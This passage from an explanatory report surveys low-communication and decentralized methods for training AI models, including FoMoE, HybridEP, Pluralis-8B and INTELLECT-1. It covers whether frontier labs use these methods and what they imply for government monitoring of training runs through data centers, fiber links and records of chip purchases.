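In DiLoCo, every site must hold a complete copy of the model. A campus with 100,000 GPUs easily has enough memory for this, but a small data center may not, and home computers certainly don't.

*FoMoE* (Sani, Cao et al., 2026) reduced this burden for mixtures of experts. Each site stores only some of the experts and sends only those when the sites synchronize. If the model assigns a token to an expert that the site doesn't have, the site can skip that expert. The method reduced traffic by up to 1.42 times compared with other low-communication methods, and by up to 45 times compared with data parallelism.

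Quality fell when fewer sites shared each expert, and the best compromise was about four sites per expert. Sani and colleagues measured this only on small models, the main one with 54 million parameters, and calculated their figures for a 100-billion-parameter model. The method matters most for small sites, since a large company could store all the experts at each campus.

*HybridEP* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead moves some of the experts to the data. Experts compress better than the data that passes through them, and the system can send them before it needs them. Over slow links, this made training up to 5.6 times faster than with existing mixture-of-experts systems.

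Pluralis Research went furthest toward using home computers. Avraham and colleagues used its Agora system to train Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, on 500 billion tokens over 40 days in May and June 2026. Outsiders contributed 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, though only about 60 took part at a time. Each machine needed a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second.

Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven pipeline stages, so no machine had to hold all of it. They reduced the two kinds of traffic in different ways:

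- Between stages, they restricted the activations to a small set of directions that every machine knew in advance. This cut an exchange of 671 megabits to about a hundredth of that.
- Machines that held the same stage averaged only 5% of their parameters, chosen at random, every 20 steps. They kept training while the numbers traveled.

For each unit of theoretical computing power, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a comparable run on a cluster of H100s. Its loss was slightly higher than that of a run on a central cluster, which used the same compression and covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The comparison therefore shows that using unreliable home machines did little harm, but it doesn't show how the compression itself affected the loss. Pluralis ran the first and last stages on its own machines, which supplied 30% of the computing power.

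### Frontier methods without frontier amounts of computing

Training Pluralis-8B took about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly 1/16,000 as many as Grok 4. In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that training over the internet is probably feasible at frontier scale, but that the organizers of such projects are unlikely to gather enough computing power for it this decade.

Methods that reduce communication make bandwidth less of an obstacle to training. With ordinary data parallelism, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home connections would take about 5,000 years. But Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, using only two methods to save bandwidth. Its machines took 100 inner steps between exchanges and sent 8-bit numbers. They computed for 38 minutes at a time and then synchronized for seven. Epoch AI estimates that using 4-bit numbers and sending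 only the most important quarter of them would allow a model eight times as large, which would take about 64 times as much computing to train. Nobody has yet tested all the available methods together at scale.

The supply of chips is the bigger problem. The largest active network Epoch AI found had about a three-hundredth of the effective computing power of a frontier data center. Decentralized runs had been growing 20-fold a year and frontier runs 5-fold, so if both trends held, the two would meet after about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the faster trend can last that long, and compared the networks with two earlier projects:

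- Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, could at its peak have carried out a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to GPT-4.
- The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money would buy an AI site of roughly a gigawatt, enough for a frontier run in 2025.

This forecast concerns volunteers and small companies. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call such community projects "decentralised" and runs across several large clusters "distributed", and say that policy debates often confuse the two. A company with several campuses already has the chips, so it could use DiLoCo between campuses without recruiting outside participants.

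### Do large labs use these methods?

Separating rollouts from updates is well established. ByteDance uses TensorHub in production, and Ye and colleagues describe spare inference chips in a second data center as a realistic case at the company. ByteDance therefore probably generates some rollouts in a different data center from its training chips.

The best evidence for pretraining comes from Google, which has tested Decoupled DiLoCo on variants of its Gemma 4 models. Douillard calls the method practical for "production-level" pretraining, but says of Google's larger plans only that the company is "exploring" such approaches. The multi-site runs that Google has described in detail, up to Gemini 2.5, were synchronous. OpenAI's staff discussed "semi-synchronous" training only as a possibility for much larger runs. A lab could be using such a method without announcing it, but there is no public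 confirmation that any has done so for a released frontier model.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, a news article from September 2025, reports hints that labs were quietly training across data centers. It quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft had signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies. But those contracts suggest Microsoft expected to need high bandwidth, which DiLoCo would largely make unnecessary. Epoch AI thinks frontier companies are unlikely to train over the public internet, because they can afford more efficient data centers. Large labs also have a good reason to stay with synchronous training between sites, because a fast link costs little compared with the chips, and buying one may be better than accepting even a slightly worse model.

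### What a missing link says

A builder without a fast link between sites may still plan to pretrain at one of them, or across all of them with a method like DiLoCo. The lack of a fast link is therefore only weak evidence that the builder doesn't plan to pretrain, and it will become weaker as these methods improve.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that half of all companies with several large sites plan to pretrain across them. At first, 80% of the companies with such a plan build a very fast link between their sites, and so do 10% of the others. Later, half of the planners that would have built the link use a low-communication method instead.

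| | Share of planners with a fast link | Chance of a plan if the link exists | Chance of a plan if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous methods only | 80% | 89% | 18% |
| Half switch to low-communication methods | 40% | 80% | 40% |

A fast link between sites is still good evidence of a plan, but observers can now infer much less from the absence of such a link. The networks inside the sites are more reliable evidence, because the chips within each DiLoCo site still train synchronously. A site that does a large share of a frontier run therefore needs a fast network connecting all the chips it uses for that run.

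### Monitoring training by watching large sites

Some proposals for regulating AI rely on governments being able to find frontier training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that most monitoring schemes assume such runs take place in large, identifiable data centers, and calls this assumption "increasingly fragile". It also warns of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud companies so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. Kryś and colleagues add that a run spread over many places is harder to shut down.

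By a rough calculation, a run the size of Grok 4 could be split among 20 sites of about 12 megawatts each. At the efficiency Epoch AI assumes for Fairwater, the run would take about 100,000 H100s for 100 days, or 5,000 chips per site. Those would draw 6.5 megawatts, judging by the power Colossus drew in 2024. But DiLoCo loses more quality as sites are added. If that loss continued to grow as Epoch AI's figures suggest, the developer would need about 80% more chips to make up for it, or 9,000 chips and 12 megawatts per site. That is a hundredth of the power of Colossus 2, so a search of satellite images for giant campuses would miss all 20 sites.

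But the developer would still need 180,000 chips. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the cost per chip for Colossus 1, the chips and their buildings would cost around $8 billion. This supports what Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the governance of computing power, told Transformer: that fears about monitoring were overstated. They argued that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers for a frontier model, however scattered the sites are, and that governments can track those companies' chip purchases. Kryś and colleagues also expect export controls to remain useful, because they apply to the chips, not to how a developer connects them.

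Transformer's article also argues that a developer would need large fiber projects to connect the sites, and that these projects would be easy to notice. Google's test across four regions undermines that argument, because links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second were enough to train its 12-billion-parameter model. Even a frontier model might need only a few terabits per second, which a handful of existing fibers can carry. Reinforcement learning makes detection harder, as the article acknowledges, because rollout sites can be small and need no special network.

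Smaller models are more likely to escape oversight altogether. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized projects limit which models a government can regulate through large data centers, because volunteers will be able to train any model below a certain size, and that size is growing. For frontier runs, records of who buys and rents chips would be more useful than maps of buildings and cables. Cloud companies know how much each customer uses, but to notice a customer who rents a modest number of chips from each of several companies, they would have to share that information with a government or one another.
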